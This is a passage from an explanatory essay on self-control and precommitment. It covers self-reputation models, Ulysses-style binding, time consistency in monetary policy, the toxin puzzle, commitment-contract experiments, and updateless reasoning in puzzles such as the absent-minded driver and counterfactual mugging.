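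Holding out gets her 10 instead of 4, a gain of 6, so if only one day mattered, she would hold out with a strong will and give up with a weak one. She does this on the second day, which is the last. Trying that day is worth 6 to her if she is strong and 4 if she is weak. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she is strong, trying is worth 5.2 on average, which is more than the 5 that smoking straight away seems to offer. If she is sure she is weak, trying is worth only 4, so she smokes straight away.

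Suppose she has a weak will and the craving comes on the first day. If she gives up and remembers it, she will know tomorrow that she is weak, because a strong-willed person would have held out. She will then smoke straight away and get 3, when by trying she would have got 4. Giving up today therefore reduces what she gets tomorrow by 1. With today's gain of 6, holding out is worth 7, which is more than the 6.7 of discomfort she feels, so she holds out.

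This is a more exact answer to Bratman. Holding out prevents discouraging evidence that would have changed what she did later. It doesn't strengthen her will or bind her tomorrow. If she could remember exactly how bad the craving had been, she would know the strength of her will whatever she did, and she would no longer have this reason to hold out.

The mechanism also requires her to remember her lapses. If she had only an even chance of remembering this one, the expected loss from giving up would be 0.5, holding out would be worth 6.5, and she would give in. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why keeping a diary or putting money for different purposes in separate envelopes can help. An envelope makes it harder to forget having spent the rent, though it doesn't prevent the spending. A diary works only if writing a convincing lie is so much trouble that a person who has lapsed would rather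 leave the page blank.

Outside control can weaken self-control. A child whose parents force her to behave learns nothing about her own willpower, and in the model she may later lack the confidence to try to behave on her own.

Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged that no study had directly tested whether personal rules work because people care about their reputation with themselves. They saw Kirby and Guastello's experiment as the closest evidence, but people might have switched for other reasons. The model shows how a precedent could matter to a rational person, which Bratman's objection seemed to rule out. It doesn't show how often people's rules depend on this.

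### When the fear of a precedent goes too far

A rule that depends on self-trust can also make someone hold out when she shouldn't. Suppose the smoker is ill one day in ten, and on those days her discomfort from holding out is 6.5 instead of 4. The gain from holding out is still 6, so if she judged such a day by itself in advance, she would want to give in.

If she could always confirm afterwards whether she had been ill, she could follow the rule "hold out unless ill". She would learn nothing about her willpower from giving up on a sick day, because she would do so whether her will was strong or weak. But if she can't later distinguish a real illness from one she has talked herself into, a weak will would lead her to give up on ordinary days too and blame her health. Bénabou and Tirole show that she cannot sustain the flexible rule in these conditions.

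She can sustain a rule without exceptions. Under this rule, she never lapses if her will is strong, so any lapse proves that it is weak. With a weak will, she now holds out on the nine ordinary days in ten, and with a strong will she also holds out when she is ill. The discomfort of holding out while ill feels like 8.1 to her, more than the 6 she gains that day. But a lapse would also convince her that her will was weak, so she would smoke straight away the next day and lose another 2.8 on average. Her total loss from lapsing would be 8.8, which is more than the discomfort of holding out.

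The rule gives her more self-control if she is weak, but does her too much harm on sick days if she is strong. Bénabou and Tirole also describe a worse, compulsive pattern. Strong-willed people hold out when they shouldn't, to prove that they are not weak, while weak-willed people give in every time. The rigidity then brings no extra self-control. Bénabou and Tirole give misers, workaholics and people with anorexia as examples. In the model, such people act this way because they fear their weakness for the present, though to an observer they may seem to care too much about the future. The pattern is more likely when people have little confidence in themselves and when they can't check their excuses afterwards.

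The excuse "just this once" can be tested by whether its reason can be confirmed later, as well as by how often it will recur. A smoker can safely make an exception for illness if she will later be able to confirm that she was ill. A doctor's note from that day would confirm it, but a memory of having felt unwell might not. Without such a record, it is reasonable to refuse every exception, though the more often she really is ill, the more justified exceptions she gives up.

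There is some evidence that people think their own rules are too strict. In a study by Kivetz and Simonson that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people chose in advance the prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About 25 per cent chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative to cash was credit towards grocery bills, 92 per cent took the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible, such as the rent.

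## Precommitment: binding oneself in advance

The people who chose a massage over cash were keeping themselves from spending the prize on rent. Their choice was a *precommitment*, a step that removes a later option or makes it harder to choose.

Adopting a rule, or intending to follow it, doesn't change what the chooser will face later. Suppose the driver decides that three loops is the best plan and firmly intends to stick to it. When the third loop fails, a fourth still costs $2. If the driver has also promised the passenger $10 for any fourth loop, and the passenger is sure to collect, the fourth loop costs $12.

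This driver doesn't need the promise, because stopping after three loops was already the better choice at that point. Binding oneself helps when the best policy in advance requires an act that won't be the best choice at the moment. The economists Robert Strotz and Thomas Schelling independently described the main cases in the mid-1950s. Strotz wrote about people whose preferences change between planning and acting, and Schelling about people whose results depend on what others expect them to do.

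### Ulysses and his ropes

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to shipwreck, and he knows that once he hears it he will no longer want to sail past. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard example of precommitment.

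Strotz showed that a person who keeps reconsidering his plan for spreading his spending over time will stick to it only if he discounts exponentially. Someone who discounts in another way and doesn't notice the problem keeps making plans and dropping them, and Strotz called him a spendthrift. Someone who does notice can precommit or, if he can't, choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz called this second strategy consistent planning, and later writers call it *sophisticated choice*.

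The footballer's case illustrates the difference. In the pub, a drink is worth 50 to him and staying sober 40, but a day earlier the drink was worth 25 and sobriety 28.6. Suppose that, on the earlier day, his coach offers him extra tuition at the next training session for an immediate fee worth 5 to him. The tuition raises the benefit of arriving sober from 100 to 120, but is useless if he has been drinking.

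If he trusts himself to stay sober, he pays for the tuition, because 120/3.5 − 5 = 29.3 is more than the 28.6 he would get by staying sober without it. In the pub, sobriety with the tuition is worth 120/2.5 = 48, which is still less than the 50 from drinking, so he drinks and wastes the fee. By the previous day's standards, he ends up with 25 − 5 = 20. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he will drink, so he doesn't pay the fee and ends up with 25, but he still drinks. If he could guarantee that he would stay sober, he would pay for the tuition and get 29.3, so the day before he would give up as much as 4.3 for a reliable way to bind himself.

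Strotz saw precommitment in everyday life. He took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest, and he thought people joined savings clubs with poor returns for a similar reason. The economist Alfred Marshall had earlier noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a stock at home would have been cheaper. But according to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to trace the need for such measures to the way people discount delayed rewards.

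Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to pay to keep options open. Binding oneself against a foreseen temptation can prevent a response to an unforeseen danger, as the rope that kept Ulysses from the Sirens would also have kept him from escaping a fire on the ship.

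Precommitment isn't always prudent. Strotz pointed out that someone who buys a car with nothing to pay for two months has committed himself to later costs for a present pleasure. He doubted that anyone could say which of a person's conflicting wishes ought to count, since a person over time is like a succession of different people. He suggested trusting people's decisions about how much to save and spend when those decisions take effect a couple of years later, because no date in the plan is then close enough to tempt them.

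### Commitments that other people can see

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a person who binds himself to influence someone else, rather than to resist temptation. A buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this. If the buyer just announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, he has to accept it, and the bet costs the buyer nothing.

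The buyer's bet is useless unless the seller knows about it, whereas Ulysses' ropes would have held him even if nobody had seen them. The buyer must also be unable to undo the bet. The seller might find the person on the other side of it and offer him a small sum to cancel. That person may well accept, since he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people, or with somebody the seller can't easily reach.

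Schelling found the same tactic in wage negotiations. Union officials who want $2 an hour sometimes persuade their members that anyone who settles for much less must be incompetent. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without risking their jobs, and the employers can see this. The danger is that both sides might bind themselves to incompatible demands, making agreement impossible. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he saw the tactic used constantly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

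A government can also gain by limiting its later choices. Besides the flood plain, Kydland and Prescott gave the example of patents. Once somebody has invented a drug, the most efficient policy is to let every manufacturer produce it. But if inventors expected this, fewer would pay for the research. A government therefore has to set the length of patents by considering how inventors will respond, and then honour the patents even when cancelling them would be better at that moment.

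### Why a promise of low inflation fails

The best-known application is to monetary policy. Kydland and Prescott assume that unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the government wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ),

where π is the inflation rate in per cent and πᵉ is the rate the public expects. The first term is the harm that inflation does, and the second is the benefit of surprising the public. The table gives the loss in four cases, and a lower number is better.

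| Inflation the government chooses | Public expects 0 | Public expects 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |

Raising inflation adds to the harm at a rate of π and to the benefit at a rate of 2, whatever the public expects. A government that decides year by year therefore raises inflation until it reaches 2 per cent. The public can work this out and expects 2 per cent, so nobody is surprised, unemployment stays where it was, and the loss is 2. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and the public believed it, the loss would be 0.

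An announcement alone won't achieve this. If the public believed it, the government could still choose 2 per cent inflation and reduce its loss to −2. The public can foresee this temptation, so it doesn't believe the announcement. A government that keeps its word anyway has the worst result at first, a loss of 4, because people have set their wages for inflation that never comes.

Kydland and Prescott say the problem arises because nothing makes later officials consider how their choices affect what people expect now. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households, so conflicts of interest aren't the cause. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize calls this a problem of time consistency.

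Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, described discretion as a kind of rule that guarantees nothing about the government's later behaviour. The advantage of a fixed rule over discretion is then the guarantee. The rule "zero inflation" is worth 2 more than discretion if people can rely on it, and no more than discretion otherwise.

Barro and Gordon (1983) showed in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that a government that sets inflation every year may be able to provide some of this guarantee through its reputation. Suppose that if the government breaks its rule, the public expects 2 per cent inflation the next year and then trusts the government again. Breaking a rule of zero inflation brings a gain of 2 now and a loss of 2 a year later. If the government gives next year even slightly less weight than this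 year, the gain outweighs the loss, so the public can't trust it to keep the rule.

It can trust a less ambitious rule. Let the rule allow inflation of *r* per cent, and let *q* be the weight the government gives to next year. Breaking the rule gains (2 − *r*)²/2 now and costs *q*(4 − *r*²)/2 later. The two are equal when

*r* = 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

The lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is about 0.11 per cent when *q* is 0.9 and 0.67 per cent when *q* is 0.5. The more the government discounts the future, the closer this rate comes to the 2 per cent it would choose under discretion. Reputation would also fail to restrain the government if everyone knew which year was the last. The government would choose 2 per cent in that year whatever it had done before, so it would have no reputation to protect in the year before that, and so on back to the start.

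Another remedy is to take the decision away from those who feel the temptation. Elster interpreted the creation of central banks as precommitment by voters who foresaw that they would want to meddle with interest rates. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he partly withdrew the comparison between politics and Ulysses, because Ulysses had only himself tied to the mast, while people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities.

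### The toxin puzzle

The government in the inflation example would be better off if it could simply intend to keep its rule and the public could see that intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case that tests whether an intention can replace a binding device.

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you are certain is accurate will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to receive the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

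You would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight. If you plan to change your mind once you have the money, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that.

A binding device would get you the money, but the billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives. Without that rule, you could sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party unless you drink. You would then have a good reason to drink in the afternoon and no difficulty intending to at midnight. The contract also rules out hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts.

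Kavka concludes that you probably can't win the prize. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. The prize gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, reached a similar result using a mathematical model. The action it identified as best is irrational, so a rational player can't use it.

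The philosopher David Gauthier answered that a rational person can win, and should then drink the toxin. He compared whole plans. Someone who forms the intention and carries it out gets $1 million and a day's illness, which is much better than getting neither, so he thought the plan's success was a reason to complete it. Michael Bratman disagreed. He argued that by the afternoon you control only whether you become ill, and you won't regret having left the toxin in the vial. On his view, a rational person who understands the offer would not drink, and therefore can't form the intention at midnight. They disagree about resolute choice, which Quinn recommended to the self-torturer.

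Your preferences in the puzzle stay the same, unlike the footballer's. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, you would most like to have the money without the illness, so temptation plays no part. The best plan differs from the best act because the payment depends on what you intend as well as on what you do. The public's expectations matter to the government in a similar way, but the public has no scanner, so it judges by the government's incentives.

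On either Gauthier's or Bratman's view, an intention to drink the toxin can earn the money only for someone who would in fact drink it. Kavka describes one such person, who takes pride in never releasing himself from a promise to himself. Not drinking would hurt his pride, so his promise does change his later options. Anyone who lacks this pride and chooses each act by its remaining consequences needs a device that the contract forbids.

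### One rule for several games

A general rule can also be a binding device. A shop that refuses every late return may lose a little goodwill each time, but customers who know it never makes exceptions will stop asking for them. In *Rule Rationality* (2015), Heller and Winter modelled this advantage of treating different situations alike.

In the simplest example, two players face either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, each with probability ½. In both games, each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 9 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0. The games differ only in what the defector gets in that case, which is 9.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 8.5 in the Stag Hunt.

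Players who respond to each game separately will both defect in the first one, since defecting leaves each better off whatever the other does. In the second game they may cooperate. Their average payoff is therefore at most (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

In Heller and Winter's model, each player decides in advance whether to distinguish between the games, and the other player sees that decision. If both treat the games alike and cooperate, each gets 9. Neither can then defect in the first game alone, and defecting in both would also average (9.5 + 8.5)/2 = 9. If one player distinguishes between the games, the other sees this and defects in both, which leaves each with 1. The rule requires cooperation in the first game, where defecting would be better, but a player still benefits from following it because of how the other player responds.

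This advantage depends on the other player being able to see whether a player distinguishes the games. If a player could distinguish them in secret, he would defect in the first and cooperate in the second, for an average of (9.5 + 9)/2 = 9.25. Heller and Winter point out that when nobody can see which games the others distinguish, players respond to each game separately in every equilibrium. In this example, a small chance of being noticed is enough to remove the incentive to make a secret exception. If the other player notices with probability *s*, the exception yields 9.25 − 8.25*s* on average, which falls below 9 once *s* exceeds about 3 per cent. The threshold is so low because the exception gains only a quarter of a point if unnoticed and loses eight points if noticed.

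In an earlier version, Heller and Winter (2013) showed that visible rules have no such advantage in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, players who follow a rule across several games can't do better on average than those who respond to each game separately, and even a small chance that a departure from the rule goes unnoticed makes the rule unstable.

Their model also improves on Aumann's account of the ultimatum game. If people treat that game like an ordinary negotiation, in which someone who rejects an offer can make a counteroffer, they may reject low offers in both. When the two games are equally likely, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing in the ultimatum game and the whole sum in the negotiation, or half on average, so she will reject anything less than half in either game. Critics objected that Aumann could group situations however he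 liked, but in this model the players' own choices determine the grouping. The model also has a second equilibrium, in which the responder distinguishes the two games and accepts an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, so it explains how refusals could persist but does not predict that they will.

### People who buy commitments

Economists have tested precommitment in everyday life, mostly by offering people contracts that restrict access to savings or penalise failure. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, arranged for a bank in the Philippines to offer randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a goal they had set. Of these clients, 28 per cent opened an account. After a year, bank savings in the group that received the offer had risen by about 80 per cent relative to the control group. Since most of that group had declined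 the account, its effect on the people who used it was probably much larger, although the figure would also include any money they had moved from elsewhere.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account where they could deposit money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine, and lost it to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. If the offer had no effect on people who declined it, about 27 of every 100 who accepted quit because of it.

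A contract can do harm if its penalty is too weak. Suppose the footballer predicts that he will value sobriety at 45 in the pub, but he will actually value it at 40. He signs a contract with a penalty of 6 for drinking, expecting to stay sober because the penalty lowers the value of the drink from 50 to 44. In the pub, 44 is still more than 40, so he drinks and pays the penalty. He would have been better off with no contract, or with a penalty above 10.

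John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, found evidence of this mistake among low-income savers in the Philippines, who chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing a payment. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of those who took the contract defaulted and lost money. Defaults were most common among people who knew that they lacked self-control but underestimated how much. People who are unaware that they lack self-control have no reason to sign a contract, and people who fully understand how much they lack it can choose a large enough penalty or refuse to sign.

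The evidence on exercise and weight is weaker. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) paid workers at a large American company to go to the gym. The payments alone had only modest long-run effects, but workers who were also offered a commitment contract still went more often several years later. In a review of commitment devices for weight loss, Sheridan and colleagues (2019) could combine only three trials, with 409 participants. Those with a commitment lost an average of 1.5 kg more in the short term, but the estimate was imprecise.

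Usually only 10 to 30 per cent of people accept a commitment contract, and some of those may not want to bind themselves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members contracts that rewarded them for going more often and, separately, contracts that rewarded them for going less often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Someone who only wants help to exercise would not want both, so many people had probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. The contracts increased exercise, but the researchers estimated that offering them left people worse off overall. When they told people more about their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

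A milder commitment may work just as well, with less risk. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, offered men in Malawi either an ordinary appointment for an HIV test or a contract under which they would lose a deposit if they didn't get tested. Appointments more than doubled the testing rate, and they helped most among men who wanted a commitment. Many of those who chose the contract lost their deposits, whereas a man who misses an appointment loses no money, though he may feel embarrassed.

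## Choosing a policy instead of an act

People can bind themselves in advance, by signing a contract or booking an appointment, only if they foresee the choice they want to guard against. Someone who meets an unexpected offer may realize too late that they would have wanted to bind themselves, but they can still do what they would have bound themselves to do. This is *updateless reasoning*, which means following the policy that is best according to one's prior beliefs, whatever one then observes. Meacham's advice to Eve, to stop taking pieces of apple where she would have bound herself to stop, has the same form. Unlike a resolute chooser, an updateless chooser need not have adopted the plan beforehand.

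### Two ways to use an observation

Suppose a chooser gives each possible state of the world *w* a probability P(*w*) before observing anything. Policy-level reasoning picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π),

where U(*w*, π) is the value of the result in state *w* for someone with policy π, and Σ means adding up over all the states. The chooser then does whatever that policy assigns to the actual observation.

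The more familiar method starts with the observation *o*. The chooser uses it to revise the probabilities and then picks the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*w* | *o*) × U(*w*, *a*),

where P(*w* | *o*) is the probability of *w* given *o*. States that the observation has ruled out drop out of the second sum but stay in the first.

For the driver at the parking meter, both methods give the same answer. Skipping the ticket is the best act after seeing the warden leave, and the best policy also assigns that act to that observation. The states in which the warden stays don't affect the comparison, because what the driver would do after seeing her leave makes no difference in those states.

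The methods can disagree when the result in one state depends on what the chooser would have done in another. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an automated stock trader and a blackmailer who can predict exactly what it will do. The blackmailer has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million to stop it. He will release the virus only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a trader that picks the best act at that point will pay. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. If the trader's policy is to refuse, he foresees that too and doesn't release it, so the trader loses nothing.

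Their other blackmailer exploits a trader that treats its own act as evidence. The trader thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The blackmailer, a reliable predictor who knows whether there is a scandal, sends a letter asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. The blackmailer explains all this in the letter. The trader can therefore infer that there is no scandal if it pays and that there is one if it refuses. Paying looks like a loss of $100 million instead of $150 million, although it can't prevent a scandal.

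Paying is the worse policy when the losses are averaged in advance. A trader that would pay loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is, for an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A trader that would refuse loses $150 million only when there is a scandal, for an average of $0.6 million.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that wherever the two methods disagree, people who choose a policy do better on average, judged by the beliefs they held in advance, than people who choose acts after observing. A policy chooser can always copy the other method, but the reverse isn't true. The main dispute is whether the average by those earlier beliefs is the right measure.

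Wei Dai turned the idea into a general theory, *updateless decision theory*, in 2009. A reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where Dai published it, explains a flaw in the first version. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and offers you a choice of $10 or $20, but gives you nothing if you would have chosen differently after the other result. If you expect that you would have asked for $10 after the other result, asking for $10 is best now. Dai's first version chose each act separately, by its value as judged before the toss, so it could choose $10 after either result. The second version compares whole policies. It always picks $20, because asking for $20 after either result brings $20, asking for $10 after either brings $10, and asking for different amounts brings nothing.

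Dai's theory also changes what counts as a consequence of a choice. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other program gets 0. A program that takes the other's act as given gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But identical programs will do the same thing, so Dai treats the choice as settling what both do. Cooperating then gets each program 2 instead of 1. To apply this generally, one has to say what would have happened if a program had given an output that it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of this.

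### The absent-minded driver

A policy can also conflict with the best act when there is no predictor, if the chooser forgets. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein revisit their example of this in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). A man driving home must leave the motorway at the second exit. He gets 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

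The driver who was looking for parking could count loops, but this driver can't count exits, so he can't follow the rule "take the second exit". If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his average result is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Over 900 evenings, he would leave at the first exit 300 times, leave at the second 200 times and drive past both 400 times. That brings 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 an evening.

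Suppose he now reaches an exit and reconsiders. In those 900 evenings he stands at the first exit 900 times and at the second 600 times, so he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that this is the first. From the first exit, a probability of *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. From the second it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. The average is

0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. Changing to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. Yet a driver who used 1/3 every evening would get only 1 on average. His preferences are the same as when he set out, and he knew then that he would reach an exit.

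The recalculation takes the 0.6 from a plan of continuing two times in three and uses it to judge a different plan. A driver who continued one time in three would reach the second exit less often, so the chance that he was at the first would be 0.75. One reader of Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* pointed this out. Another let the chance vary with *p* and got a best *p* of about 0.53, which is still too low. The second reader explained that this formula counts an evening twice if the driver reaches both exits, although he collects only one result.

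Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that there is no paradox if the driver recognises that he controls only his choice at his current exit and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, his expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

| | At the first exit (chance 0.6) | At the second exit (chance 0.4) | Average |
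|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Leaving and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan. If he continued more than two times in three, leaving would be better now, and if he continued less often, continuing would be better. The only stable plan is therefore the one that was best in advance.

Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced, and asked what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to think of a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances at the other exit. If he assumes instead that his decision now will also hold at any later exit, the only plan he won't want to revise is to leave with probability 5/9. That plan is worth about 1.19 in advance, less than 4/3. They concluded that one can reasonably analyse the problem in several ways and that decision theory can't supply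 a single right answer.

Dai thought there was a simpler answer, which Aumann and colleagues had not argued against. At each exit, the driver can remember the best plan or work it out again, then carry it out without needing to estimate which exit he is at. This gives the right result, but Dai admitted that ignoring a probability that seems relevant was unsatisfying.

Real people change their minds in such problems. In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan had subjects choose strategies for a game of this kind, once when planning and once when acting. The two choices differed systematically in all four versions of the experiment, which used ten sets of payoffs.

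### When choosing at the moment is good enough

Aumann and colleagues' method can keep the driver at a terrible plan as well as at the best one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a motorway with three identical exits, where the driver gets 6 if he leaves at the third and 0 otherwise. If he continues past each exit with probability *p*, his average result is 6*p*²(1 − *p*), which peaks at about 0.89 when *p* = 2/3. But if his plan is always to leave, he knows that any exit he sees must be the first. If he continues just this once, he will leave at the second exit and still get 0. He therefore has no reason to change, although almost any other plan would be better.

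This driver reasons as *causal decision theory* recommends, asking only what his present act will cause. Under *evidential decision theory*, a chooser asks what results to expect given that they perform the act. A driver who reasons this way would assume that if he changes his choice at this exit, he also makes the same change at the others, and would see that continuing half the time yields 0.75 on average.

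Evidential choosers can also settle on a worse plan when they face two situations they can tell apart. Suppose a person chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Two lefts bring 1, two rights bring 2, and a mixture brings nothing. If she expects to go left the second time, going left is best the first time, and vice versa. She would still have no reason to switch if two rights brought 1,000. Tewolde and colleagues report that the best plan always passes the evidential test, and that any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. Neither implication holds in reverse. Someone who already knows the best plan can therefore justify each act in it at the time, but improving one act at a time may not lead to that plan.

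Finding the best plan in advance can also be difficult. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems, including some about AI agents that can't tell a test from real use. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28 per cent of them. In the tabulated cases where it did finish, much faster methods that look for small improvements found equally good plans. The paper also includes an example in which these faster methods settle on a plan arbitrarily worse than the best.

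Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked a similar question about choosers whom others can predict. They start with Newcomb's problem. You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. The best policy is to take only the closed box. But as in the toxin puzzle, the money is already there or not when you act, so a causal chooser takes both boxes.

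But the predictor may have made her prediction by simulating you, and a simulated person might not be able to tell, just as the driver can't tell the two exits apart. If you think there is an even chance that you are in the simulation, taking one box has a 0.5 chance of causing her to put in the million and a 0.5 chance of costing you $1,000. Even a causal chooser would then prefer taking one box, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

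Cooper and colleagues extended this to cases where nobody runs a simulation but other people's behaviour depends on the chooser's policy in some other way. They proved that if the dependence is smooth, a causal chooser with suitable beliefs about where they are will find the best policy acceptable. In some cases where the dependence jumps suddenly, for example because a predictor reacts only above some threshold, no reasonable beliefs will always have this effect. One may also doubt that people in Newcomb's problem itself should think they are simulations merely because somebody has predicted what they will do.

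### Counterfactual mugging

Following the best policy makes a person rich in Newcomb's problem, but Vladimir Nesov devised a problem in which it can leave them with only a loss. In the version on LessWrong, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

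| | Heads | Tails | Average in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| You would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is tossed, the best policy is to pay if it lands tails. Once it has landed tails, you can only lose $100 or keep it. In Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, you couldn't precommit, because you first heard of the game when Omega told you how the coin had landed, and Omega will never come back. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a case that didn't happen can count as winning.

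An updateless chooser pays because it still counts the heads case after seeing tails, whereas a causal or evidential chooser drops that case and refuses. According to LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory, causal and evidential choosers would both have agreed in advance to pay, but they have different deadlines for committing. A causal chooser would commit only before Omega examined it to make the prediction, because a later commitment couldn't affect what Omega predicts. An evidential chooser would commit at any time until it learned how the coin had landed.

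Many people find it easier to accept paying when they imagine Omega as a regular visitor. Over 100 visits, someone who always pays can expect to receive $10,000 about 50 times and lose $100 about 50 times, for a net gain of about $495,000. The person who pays is also the one who benefits, just as the driver who buys a meter ticket every evening is the one who avoids the fines. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that even a causal chooser seems to have reason to pay if the offer will recur, since paying now improves the chance of getting $10,000 next time.

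Suppose Omega visits each of 1,000 people once, tossing a separate coin for each, and all of them would pay if asked. About 500 receive $10,000 and about 500 lose $100. The group gains nearly $5 million, and everyone in it would have been glad to join before the coins were tossed. But the losers get none of that money, and their payments don't help anyone else, since Omega judges each person separately.

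Nesov's version has one person and one toss, so if the coin lands tails, nobody receives $10,000. The $4,950 is an average of an outcome that happened and one that didn't. The results of a long series of tosses show that a disposition to pay is profitable over a series, but they can't show that someone who will never meet Omega again should pay.

In a variant of Nesov's problem, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would always pay gains $9,900 on either result, and someone who would always refuse gets nothing. Here and in Newcomb's problem, those who follow the best policy end up with more money in their actual situation. In Nesov's original problem, the person who pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a version of that person who they now know doesn't exist. One can accept policy-level reasoning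 where the actual chooser benefits without accepting it in Nesov's problem.

### The careful driver

The benefit of a policy can also be easy to miss. Suppose a man delivers bread in a small town, and his round takes 40 minutes if he drives fast. Careful driving adds five minutes. The other drivers recognise his van and treat him according to how he generally drives. By letting him in at junctions, they save him eight minutes a day if he is always careful, and four if he is careful half the time.

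| How he generally drives | Round on a fast day | Round on a careful day |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 40 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Careful half the time | 36 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Always careful | 32 minutes | 37 minutes |

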